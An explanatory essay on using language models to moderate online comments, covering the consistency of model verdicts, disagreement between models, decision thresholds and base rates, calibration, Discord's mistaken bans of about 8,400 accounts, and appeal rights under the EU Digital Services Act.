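Fasching and Lelkes tested four language models on 1,000 sentences with ten different prompts, running each prompt ten times. Within each model, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for many judges and numerical ratings, was above 0.9. Each model's verdicts hardly changed, even though some prompts defined hate speech and others did not. But the sentences came from blunt templates like "All [group] are criminals", and few would have been as borderline as comment B.

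Palla and colleagues found that verdicts were less stable on real text. They had GPT-4o-mini classify requests that users had typed to create playlists. Moderators had already sorted these requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning. The model was right 78.90% of the time with one version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise version, a difference well within chance. Yet its accuracy within individual categories differed between the two versions, so it must have given different verdicts on some of the same requests.

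The paper doesn't report how many requests the two versions disagreed on, and their overall accuracies hardly narrow it down. The share could be anywhere from almost zero, if they made nearly the same mistakes, to 42%, if their mistakes didn't overlap at all. An operator who checked only average accuracy would see no reason to worry in either case.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which introduced a set of Bluesky posts called ModerationBench, varied how much of Bluesky's policy the models received, rather than how it was worded. Between 95% and 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same. On the example forum, the other 4% to 5% would be 40,000 to 50,000 comments a day, though an operator who adds detail to a policy presumably wants some of those changes.

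Researchers often set a model's temperature to zero to reduce the randomness in how it chooses each word. This makes repeated runs more alike, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording.

### Different models, different verdicts

Before policy-as-prompt, operators trained a classifier for each task, and chance in the training could affect its verdicts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. On 34% of test items, at least two of the 35 gave opposite verdicts, an effect researchers call predictive multiplicity.

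Any two of the classifiers disagreed on only 8.3% of items, and on a typical contested item, about five disagreed with the other 30. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in a third of cases. The classifiers were also weak by today's standards. The published model was right on 83% of items in the dataset it was trained on, but on only 58% to 68% in three others.

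Hard cases don't explain all the conflicts between classifiers, because human annotators had been unanimous on some of the posts involved. A person whose post one of these classifiers removed could not have found out that an equally good classifier would have kept it, since the conflict becomes visible only when somebody compares several models.

Commercial systems differ by design as well as by chance. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven of them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. They generated 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups of people with stock hateful, neutral and positive phrases.

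On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, on a scale from 0 to 1. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. Scores varied less for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about education or social class.

Part of this spread comes from the units. A moderation service reports its confidence that a sentence is hateful, while the language models rated how hateful it was, so a score of 0.5 means different things in different systems. The units don't explain the gaps on positive sentences as well. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of Ku Klux Klan members, and OpenAI's gave 0.03. Sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with Claude and between 0.02 and 0.14 with OpenAI's service.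 The systems apparently differ in whether they treat a hateful word as enough to make a sentence hate speech, and people disagree about this too.

Fasching and Lelkes left out a definition of hate speech in this comparison because they wanted to measure what each model labels as hate speech by default. Models should agree more when they are given the same policy. On ModerationBench, where the models had Bluesky's policy, two freely downloadable models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, mostly gave the same label. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and higher on the rest.

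In the remaining disagreements, Qwen often accepted posts that Gemma had labelled "rude", probably the closest thing in Bluesky's policy to bad taste. When the researchers asked each model to cite the passages behind its decision, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. This suggests that two models can give weight to different parts of the same document, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

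### Whether the model applies the criterion it is given

Agreement between models doesn't prove that either is applying the policy. A model might flag whatever looks harmful, regardless of its instructions, and still score well on tests where most harmful-looking posts are violations. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, checked for this by pairing the same text with three different criteria:

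- Appearance: the text contains prominent offensive wording.
- Intention: the author endorses harm, as opposed to quoting, criticising or reporting it.
- Demonstration: the text itself contains usable methods or details.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because it describes no method.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on four existing datasets. When applying the appearance criterion, the models tended to flag too much, including jokes and quotations. Their results on the intention criterion varied more, as seen in two of the datasets.

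| Model | Civil Comments: accuracy | Civil Comments: recall | OpenAI's dataset: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 33% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 62% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 52% | 84% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 92% of the texts in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, correctly but caught only a quarter of the violations. Both figures are possible because violations were rare. The violations it missed were at most 8% of all comments and made up three quarters of the violations, so violations were at most about 11% of the total. In a set of 1,000 comments with 100 violations, a model could miss 75 violations, wrongly flag five acceptable comments and still be right 92% of the time. A model that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time on the same set.

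The 25% figure depends on reference labels from another model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text violated the intention criterion if it scored above 3 for both harmful theme and author's approval, and its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2.

Five people with research backgrounds in language processing then labelled 200 examples. Their majority view matched the formula's label on intention in 84% of cases, which is respectable given that any two of them agreed only 71% of the time on average. But when violations are rare, even a small rate of wrong labels can account for many of the texts labelled as violations. The two most capable models had the lowest recall on Civil Comments. They may have missed hostile intent, or their differences from GPT-4.1 may have been justified.

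Paired verdicts give stronger grounds for concern. Zhang and colleagues picked out texts for which the intention and demonstration criteria required opposite verdicts. Models got both verdicts right for 6% to 53% of these texts, depending on the model and dataset. Random guessing would give 25%, and the models did no better than that in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. These results rely on the same derived labels, but the human check deliberately included many such texts.

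All four models are now out of date, and none of the criteria concerned substance or taste. But the example forum's standard also has two requirements. If the forum's model blends them, it may count politeness as substance, and comment C will then look like an excellent contribution.

### Bluesky's policy and its annotators

ModerationBench compares newer models with people's reading of a real platform's policy. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts, including a random sample of 1,000 from Bluesky's traffic. On that sample, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of violations, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations, giving an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. It flagged no posts wrongly in the sample but caught only 12% of violations.

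The researchers judged only 2.7% of the random posts to be violations, so the scores on that sample are based on fewer than 30 violations. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where 84% were violations, Gemini's F1 was 0.92. The same model's score can be excellent or mediocre depending on how common violations are in the test. At the rates from the random sample, Gemini would remove about 33,000 of the example forum's comments a day, nearly 15,000 of them by mistake.

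Two researchers had labelled every post independently, with a kappa of 0.81. That is high for this kind of work, but the set included many easy posts, among them 1,000 from verified organisations in which nobody found a violation. Agreement was much lower on the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed, with a kappa of 0.27 when two researchers judged which model had made the better decision. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

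A better model could therefore catch more of the clear violations, but many of the disputed posts had no agreed answer, as in Reddit's moderation logs. The Bluesky annotators were also researchers, not the platform's moderators or users, and they judged each post without its thread. Their labels show how careful outsiders read the published policy, and Bluesky's community may understand it differently.

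### Judging the quality of a discussion

Most of these tests concern harm. Political scientists have long studied deliberative quality, which is closer to "substantive" and covers whether people give reasons, respond to one another and stay civil. Their results are more encouraging.

In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) compared several freely downloadable models and applied the one with the best balance of accuracy and cost to 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. They concluded that language models can reliably identify even features such as emotion and storytelling, which often depend on implicit cues. Bosley (2025) found that models applied the Discourse Quality Index, a standard scheme for coding political debate, about as reliably as human annotators. A few worked examples helped markedly, but the gains levelled off between 25 and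 50 examples.

A student thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, applied the same index to 200 contributions to British parliamentary debates. Two trained coders had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.94 on respect, 0.78 on how well speakers justified their claims and 0.48 on how they treated counterarguments. A group of four models agreed with the lead coder at 0.89, 0.74 and 0.48. The models agreed with the lead coder nearly as closely as a second trained person did, and agreement was lowest on counterarguments in both cases.

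This is good evidence that models can do more than spot offensive words, but it is less clear how far that ability extends to ordinary comments. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Kroon, Trilling and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 automated measures on 3,862 comments from YouTube and Twitter and found that some types of method performed much better than others.

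The human coders had struggled with the same comments. The study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, reports that their alpha was 0.67 for incivility but only 0.23 for rationality, the dimension closest to substance. They agreed about rationality on 70% of comments, compared with about 61% expected by chance.

Classification errors also matter less when measuring a debate than when policing it. Frey, Puschmann and colleagues were looking for patterns, and found that public figures were more civil and rational, while other users joked more and engaged more with each other. Mistakes about single comments can cancel out in such averages, but whoever wrote comment B gains nothing when the forum wrongly keeps somebody else's comment. If the forum's model counted humour against a comment, it would penalise ordinary users more than public figures.

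Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published results from actual enforcement in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). It reports that its newer AI systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 log-in theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%.

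Those are large improvements, and they are evidence against assuming that human review is always safer. Their implications for a forum are less clear. Meta doesn't give the original rate of mistakes, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Its examples also involve questions of fact, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity. Meta also kept appeals, and its policies run to about 26,000 words by ModerationBench's count, while the example forum has a one-sentence standard.

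### What a policy text leaves out

Neumann and colleagues argue that even accurate language models should only assist human decisions, because moderation involves more than comparing posts with written rules. Moderators also discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and revise their norms as the community changes. If volunteers stop applying the rules, they lose the knowledge they need to revise them, and they may start writing rules to suit the model. The position paper includes no experiment, but other studies are relevant to parts of its argument.

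The studies of deliberative quality suggest that text can convey at least part of a practice. Political scientists wrote their practice down in a coding scheme, and models given the scheme applied it about as well as trained people. ModerationBench provides similar evidence. Gemini 3.5 did no better with examples of Bluesky's past decisions than with the written policy (F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.60). If the decisions had contained much that the policy left out, the examples would probably have helped more. But they came without reasons and from a system that missed most violations, which could also explain the result.

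Bluesky's human moderators decide which posts are rude, and the company doesn't publish the rules they use. The researchers could give the models detailed guidance only for the labels that an automated service assigns, such as nudity. This may explain why the models disagreed about which posts were rude. Bluesky could fix this gap by publishing the rules.

Moderators rely partly on information that is in neither the policy nor the post. Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, analysed interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 communities. The moderators expected people to break norms and cared about what happened next. They saw users who repeatedly refused to mend their behaviour as acting in bad faith, and wanted to exclude them. A forum could give its model a record of a user's earlier warnings and how the user responded,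 but the example forum never warns anybody, so it has no such record.

Evidence also suggests that a new policy can't fully override what a model learned before. Meta trained its safety model Llama Guard to detect a fixed list of harms. Even with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, Llama Guard had an F1 of only 0.24 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta built it from.

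An accuracy score doesn't measure whether anyone will notice when the standard needs to change. Suppose the forum's model matches the regulars' idea of "substantive" perfectly in January, but by June they are tired of a kind of joke they used to enjoy. Moderators who read the forum every day would notice and argue about it. The model would keep applying the January interpretation until an operator edited the prompt. Editing a prompt is much quicker than retraining a classifier or a team of moderators, but without moderators or appeals, the operators may not find out that they need to do it.

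### One model for every comment

A consistent model treats similar comments alike, but it can also wrongly remove one type of comment every time. Cortes and Lawrence made a similar point about peer review. The model's mistakes then fall on a few people, whereas many different moderators spread their mistakes more evenly. If each author on a forum posts 100 acceptable comments a year and moderators wrongly remove 1% of them more or less at random, the average author loses one comment, and only about one author in 2,000 loses more than five.

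The other forum has the same error rate, but it uses a single model that misreads a particular style of writing. The 1% of authors who write in that style lose every post, and the others lose none.

If a user's joke is wrongly flagged, reposting it or checking it with a second copy of the same model would probably produce the same result, given how consistently models agreed with themselves in Fasching and Lelkes's tests. Posting it on another forum might help, because different systems classify the same sentence differently. Fasching and Lelkes regard that inconsistency as a problem, but it gives the user a chance of a different result.

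As more forums adopt the same model, a comment that one forum removes has less chance of surviving on another. If the next forum also asks for "substance" and sends its comments to the same model, it will probably remove comment B too. Gomez and colleagues warn of an "algorithmic leviathan", a term for algorithms that have excessive control over people's freedoms and access to resources.

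## Turning a score into a yes-or-no decision at high volume

The model on the example forum gives one of two answers about comment B, but it also produces a number that the forum never uses. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, and software can turn the scores for the two answers into a probability. If v is the raw score for "violates" and a is the raw score for "acceptable", the probability of a violation is

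p = e^v / (e^v + e^a).

A moderation system can compare p with a threshold and act when p is above it. Operators who read only the model's answer are also using a threshold, because accepting the likelier answer means removing a comment whenever p is above 0.5, even if nobody at the forum chose that number.

### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the cost of a false positive, which here means removing an acceptable comment, and let M be the cost of a miss, which means leaving a violation up. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose whichever outcome has the lower expected cost. Removing a comment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Keeping the comment has an expected cost of pM. The forum should therefore remove it only if

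(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M).

If wrongly removing a comment is as bad as leaving a violation up, the threshold for removal is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, and a comment with a 0.6 probability of being a violation stays up. A platform might consider missing an image of child abuse 99 times as bad as briefly hiding a harmless picture, and so hide any image with a probability above 0.01.

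A forum that sets its threshold at 0.8 is in effect treating one lost joke as being as bad as four dull comments left up, although nobody can measure the true ratio. An appeal lowers F, the harm of a wrongful removal, because somebody can undo part of the damage. Other things being equal, a forum without appeals should therefore set a higher threshold than one that has them.

The cost rule also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Of the comments a model rates 80% likely to be violations, about 80% should be violations. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this on nine guard models, which screen what people write to chatbots and what chatbots reply. They grouped each model's predictions by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The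 best model's average gap was 14.4 percentage points on users' messages and 11.4 on chatbots' replies. The models were generally overconfident.

A model can classify well and still give misleading probabilities. On messages designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, one guard model had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration gap of 34.9 points. These models are old, but Yadav's 2026 test of a commercial model found a similar mismatch between its stated probabilities and human ratings.

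Operators can choose a threshold without trusting the classifier's stated probability by labelling a sample of comments from their own platform, trying different thresholds on it and keeping the one whose errors do the least harm. When the standard is vague, though, people disagree about the correct labels.

### Why most removals can be wrong

Suppose that 2% of the example forum's comments violate its standard, and that the classifier is right about 95% of violations and 95% of acceptable comments. Each day it produces these results:

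| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 violations | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| 980,000 acceptable comments | 49,000 | 931,000 |

The forum removes 68,000 comments, but only 19,000 of them, or 28%, are violations. This happens even though the classifier is 95% accurate, because acceptable comments outnumber violations by 49 to one. Wrongly removing 5% of the acceptable comments therefore accounts for more removals than correctly removing 95% of the violations.

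The classifier makes 50,000 mistakes a day, whereas a forum that removed nothing would make 20,000. It catches 19,000 violations but wrongly removes 49,000 posts, so it could be worth using only if a miss is at least 2.6 times as bad as a wrong removal. Operators who think wrong removals are worse than misses would do better to switch it off.

To still catch 19,000 violations a day with nine in ten removals correct, the forum could wrongly remove only about 2,100 acceptable comments a day. The classifier would have to be right about 99.8% of acceptable comments. Raising the threshold is an easier way to improve the ratio, but the classifier would miss more violations. If a higher threshold cut the share of violations caught to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.5%, the forum would remove 14,000 violations and 4,900 acceptable comments a day, and 74% of removals would be correct.

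The 95% figures are invented, but Gemini 3.5's results on random Bluesky posts show a milder form of the same problem. Applied to the forum, those results would mean nearly 15,000 wrong removals a day.

### What "error" can mean for comment B

The table assumes that every comment either violates the standard or doesn't. Comment B doesn't fit this assumption if, as before, 60% of people would call it a violation.

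The operators could compare the decision with what they meant by "substantive and in good taste", but they may never have thought about jokes, in which case there is no intention to compare it with. If they go by majority opinion instead, removing B is correct. They could also ask what a person would decide after reading the thread and hearing from the author. That person might well keep B, because its point is easy to miss on a quick reading.

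Operators can detect some errors without settling any of this. If the model removes B but keeps an almost identical joke in an almost identical thread, at least one of the two decisions is wrong.

The cost rule still works if p is the share of people who would remove the comment. A share 1 − p of them would disagree with removing B, and a share p would disagree with keeping it. The threshold is then the share who must favour removal before the forum removes a comment. If wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as wrongly keeping one, the threshold is 80%, and B stays up because only 60% would remove it.

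The accuracy figure is harder to defend. Suppose that 100,000 of the day's comments divide people 60 to 40, as B does. A classifier that always matched the majority's judgment would still disagree with a randomly chosen person on 40,000 of them. A better classifier could not reduce that number, which is close to the 49,000 wrong removals in the table.

### How small error rates add up for one person

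Daily totals don't show how errors add up for one user over time. If a forum wrongly removes 1% of acceptable comments, a user who posts 200 acceptable comments a year loses two of them on average. If the errors are independent, the user has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of losing none, and so an 87% chance of losing at least one. The chance of losing exactly one is 27%, as is the chance of losing exactly two, which leaves about 32% for three or more.

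If the forum bans users after three removals in a year, then at a 1% false positive rate it will ban nearly a third of regulars who never broke the standard. At the 5% rate in the table, it would ban almost all of them. Letting removals expire after 90 days would prevent many of these bans. At the 1% rate, with steady posting, the chance of three wrong removals in any given 90-day period is only about 1.3%, although the chance of it happening at some point in the year is higher.

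These figures assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one model keeps misreading the same dialect or sense of humour. Suppose that 5% of users write in a style for which the false positive rate is 15%, while the rate for everybody else is about 0.26%. The average is still 1%, but the consequences are very different:

| | Errors spread evenly | Users in the misread style | Everybody else |
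|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrong removals a year | 2 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 87% | almost 100% | 41% |
| Chance of three or more | 32% | almost 100% | 1.6% |

With clustered errors, a three-removal rule would ban about 6.5% of innocent regulars instead of 32%. Most users would have little reason to complain, but about three quarters of the people wrongly banned would come from the 5% who write in the misread style. The overall false positive rate would be 1% in both cases, so an operator who tracked only that rate would miss the difference.

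### Outcomes between keeping and removing

With a threshold of 0.8, the forum removes a comment rated 0.81 just as it removes one rated 0.99, and it leaves up a comment rated 0.79 without marking it as doubtful. It could instead respond more mildly to comments that score near the threshold.

The most familiar option is to send doubtful comments to a person. Suppose that each review costs R and that the reviewer is always right. Keeping the comment costs less than a review when p is below R/M, and removing it costs less than a review when p is above 1 − R/F. If a miss costs M = 1, a wrong removal F = 4 and a review R = 0.2, the forum should keep comments below 0.2, remove those above 0.95 and send the rest to a reviewer. Comment B, at 0.6, would go to a reviewer, who can't be "always right" about it but could at least read the thread and give a reason. The forum would need more reviewers if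 the middle band were wider.

A forum can also move a doubtful comment lower on the page. Fewer people see it, but those who look can still read and answer it, so wrongly lowering a comment does less damage than wrongly removing it. But the author may never notice, and an operator who receives no complaints may start lowering comments they would have left alone if their only options were to keep or remove them.

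Warnings are more open. The forum could tell the author of "lol no" that the comment may not count as substantive, and let them post it anyway or add that they had tried five times to get a refund. A determined troll will ignore the warning, so warnings can't replace removal entirely. Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* describes a warning system that the chat platform Discord introduced. Savannah Badalich, Discord's senior director of policy, wanted to give people "who have had a bad day the chance to change".

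### Scores with adjustable strictness

Operators may disagree about how strict to be, but a model trained only on yes-or-no labels has one level of strictness built in. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the severity of harm in text from 0 to 100. An operator can then make enforcement stricter or looser by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. The paper suggests thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose.

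The researchers had a stronger language model score the training data using a written scale with five levels, from benign to extreme. They adjusted those scores to fit the data's existing safe-or-unsafe labels. They then trained FlexGuard to reproduce the adjusted scores, using a reward that grew as its score approached the target.

Ding and colleagues tested it on 2,000 messages to chatbots and 2,000 chatbot replies, which human annotators had checked and sorted into the five levels. Strict enforcement counted everything above benign as a violation, moderate enforcement also allowed low-severity text, and loose enforcement prohibited only the top two levels. For each level of strictness, they gave every system either a new threshold or new instructions. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the messages.

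| System | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 73.3 |

On chatbot replies, FlexGuard averaged 80.3 and the best rival, GPT-5, averaged 77.4. The paper's text gives this gain as 9.64%, but the scores in its table give about 3.7%. FlexGuard's advantage is therefore fairly modest, and it is clearest when a system has to work at several levels of strictness.

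Qwen3Guard did almost as well as FlexGuard under strict enforcement but lost 16 points under loose enforcement. Some of that drop comes from the test, because violations make up half the items at the strict setting but only a quarter at the loose one, and F1 tends to fall as violations become rarer. The same change applied to FlexGuard, which lost only six points. Qwen3Guard probably lost more because a model trained to separate safe from unsafe text gets little training in separating mild harm from severe harm, so moving its threshold doesn't help much.

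The example forum couldn't adopt this method as is. FlexGuard's tests covered harmful English text in chatbot conversations, and half the test items were benign, whereas 98% of the forum's comments are acceptable. People also disagree about severity. Even after adjustment, the scoring model matched human annotators' severity levels for only 72% of messages and 65% of replies, though it ranked texts in broadly the same order as they did.

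A severity score also measures how bad a comment is, while the probability in the cost rule measures how likely it is to break the standard. A score of 60 for comment B could mean that the joke is moderately tasteless, while a probability of 0.6 means that it may not be tasteless at all. Moving a severity threshold changes the policy, while moving a probability threshold changes which mistakes the forum makes in applying it. An operator with only one number can easily confuse the two. Unless the operator adds other outcomes, the forum still either removes the comment or does nothing.

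### How Discord banned 8,400 accounts by mistake

Discord had a graded response in 2026, but a software fault turned it into a ban. The platform was looking for child sexual abuse material, a much clearer category than bad taste. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) explains that the company's software converts images into digital signatures and compares them with those of known abuse images. A machine-learning model also looks for uncatalogued abuse images. Discord's policy was for staff to review anything that wasn't an exact match.

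*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (donn, 2026) reproduces in full a July 2026 thread on X in which Discord explained what had gone wrong. When the system found a possible match, it was supposed to pause the user's uploads until somebody had checked the image. A bug made it ban the account instead. Staff reviewed and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the system from lifting the bans.

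Under the cost rule, the bug raised F without changing the threshold. A platform can reasonably pause uploads on weak evidence, because an innocent user loses little by waiting, but the same evidence is far too weak to justify a ban. The human reviewers who should have limited the damage reached the right answer, but their decision had no effect.

By Discord's count, the fault hit about 8,200 accounts from May until the start of July, and 200 more over one weekend. Users drew attention to it by reporting bans for posting chessboards, Minecraft inventories and other grids. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reports that one user said the system had treated a Minecraft screenshot as child abuse material and permanently suspended the account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgement to 7 July. The company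 admitted it "should have caught this sooner".

Grid-like images accounted for only a small share of the mistaken bans. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, who linked them to the 200 weekend bans and "other benign images" to about 8,000 earlier ones. The earlier bans averaged roughly 130 to 240 a day, depending on when in May the fault began. The weekend that exposed the fault averaged about 100 a day, fewer than the weeks before it. The fault probably came to light then because the grids gave strangers an obvious sign that they had the same problem. People banned over unrelated pictures would have found it much harder to connect their cases.

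The bug also affected only a small share of Discord's users. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) puts the platform's monthly users at more than 200 million, so fewer than one in 20,000 were affected. An error on that scale would hardly change a platform-wide average, even though each person affected had lost an account, in at least one case over an apparent accusation of a serious crime.

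Discord fixed the bug and said it had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central reports that a community note, a correction added by users of X, disputed this. Discord invited anyone who still had trouble to reply to its thread, but did not explain there why harmless pictures had matched abuse material.

Central control made the repair easier. Discord could reverse thousands of bans together because they had one cause, which it couldn't have done if a thousand moderators had each made their own mistakes. Its staff had also already reviewed and cleared the accounts. If the example forum's model misread "substantive" for two months, its operators would have no such reviews and would first have to find out which of about four million removals were wrong.

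## What appeals correct and what is lost without them

Without appeals, if the example forum's model misreads the joke in comment B, nobody who can restore the comment finds out. An appeal lets the author report the mistake to someone who can, but it only helps if several steps all work.

### From notice to remedy

The person who wrote "lol no" after trying five times to get a refund can't appeal until they learn that the comment is gone. Substack hides replies without telling anyone, and Reddit's small test of removal notices leaves out everything that Rules Hub removes. An operator that sends no notices may therefore get very few complaints and conclude that its classifier is accurate.

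The commenter also needs a reason for the decision, because a notice that the comment "broke our rules" gives them nothing to answer. If the notice said that the comment gave readers no information, the commenter could reply that it came from experience. The appeal form must have space for that reply, since a form with only a button gives the forum no new information.

A second judge then has to read the comment alongside the thread and the author's explanation, and must be free to disagree with the first decision. If the author wins, the forum should restore the comment and cancel any penalty. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, describes a Romanian user whose account TikTok had suspended for hate speech. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore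 the post and remove the "strike", or penalty mark, from the account, and TikTok did so. Restoration can also fail, as it did in 2026 when Discord's reviewers cleared thousands of banned accounts but a bug kept the bans in place.

After restoring a comment on appeal, the operators can record why they restored it, change the prompt, and look for similar comments that the model removed. The commenter never sees this last step, but without it, the next person who answers "lol no" from experience will have to appeal as well.

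### Appeal rights in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes most of these steps compulsory. In the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2022, Article 17 requires any service that hosts users' content to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must name the term the user broke, explain why the content broke it, disclose any use of automation and list the user's options for redress. For comment B, "not substantive" would name the term but not explain why the comment broke it. A language model could easily write a fuller explanation, but it might not be the true one.

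Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision promptly if the complaint shows good grounds. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

It is unclear how much human work this requires. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that a person need not read every complaint, because the Act's preamble makes complaint "systems" subject to human review, not individual complaints. On their reading, software could handle most complaints while qualified staff supervised and corrected it. The text allows this, but Article 20 applies its limit to "the decisions", so a stricter reading is also reasonable.

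Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for highly complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and usually owe the platform nothing if they lose. The platform has to take part in good faith, but the body cannot force it to follow the decision. Users can still go to court.

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, though not from Article 17. If the example forum had users in the EU and was too big for the exemption, it would have to explain its removals and hear complaints about them. It might also need a clearer policy, since Article 14 requires platforms to set out their restrictions in "unambiguous" language, and "substantive and in good taste" is arguably ambiguous.

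The United States has no comparable federal law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove, and the First Amendment limits how far governments can dictate moderation. Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires the largest platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. Industry groups challenged it, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court without a final ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Americans who lose an account therefore depend mostly on whatever appeal the company offers.

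### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

A platform that hears appeals can publish an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions it reverses. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of all decisions that were wrong.

Suppose a forum removes 1,000 comments, the authors of 100 of them appeal, and the forum reverses 40 of those removals. The overturn rate is 40%. If the forum decided every appeal correctly, 40 removals were wrong and 60 were right, but nobody has checked the other 900. If all of those were right, 4% of the removals were wrong. If none were, 94% were wrong. In general, with N removals, A appeals and R reversals,

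R / N ≤ error rate ≤ (R + N − A) / N.

The answer within that range depends on who appeals. Let e be the error rate, w the share of wrongly removed authors who appeal, and c the share of correctly removed authors who do. Then

overturn rate = ew / (ew + (1 − e)c).

Even if every appeal is decided correctly, the overturn rate among appeals equals the error rate among removals only if people whose comments were wrongly removed appeal at the same rate as everyone else whose comments were removed (except when all removals are right or all are wrong). One forum might remove 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly. If 40 of those 100 commenters appeal, along with 60 of the other 900, the overturn rate is 40%. Another forum might also remove 1,000 comments, but 600 of them wrongly. If most of those 600 commenters have given up on the forum, only 40 of them may appeal, along with 60 of the other 400.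 Its overturn rate is also 40%, although it makes six times as many mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who approves every removal without reading it produces an overturn rate of zero, so a platform can improve this figure by reviewing appeals less carefully. To estimate the error rate, the forum would have to check a random sample of all its removals, including those nobody appealed.

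### What the published figures count

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed internally since the Act began to apply. Those nearly 50 million reversals are strong evidence that appeals correct a great many decisions. But the 30% is a share of appealed decisions, and the Commission doesn't say how many decisions went unappealed. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions were based on platforms' own terms rather than on reports of illegal content, so the wording of private policies matters much more here than the wording of statutes.

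Outside bodies review far fewer cases. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within its scope. It issued 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content. It reviewed the other 2,907 cases on their merits and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59%. Including the defaults would raise the rate to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform didn't supply the content.

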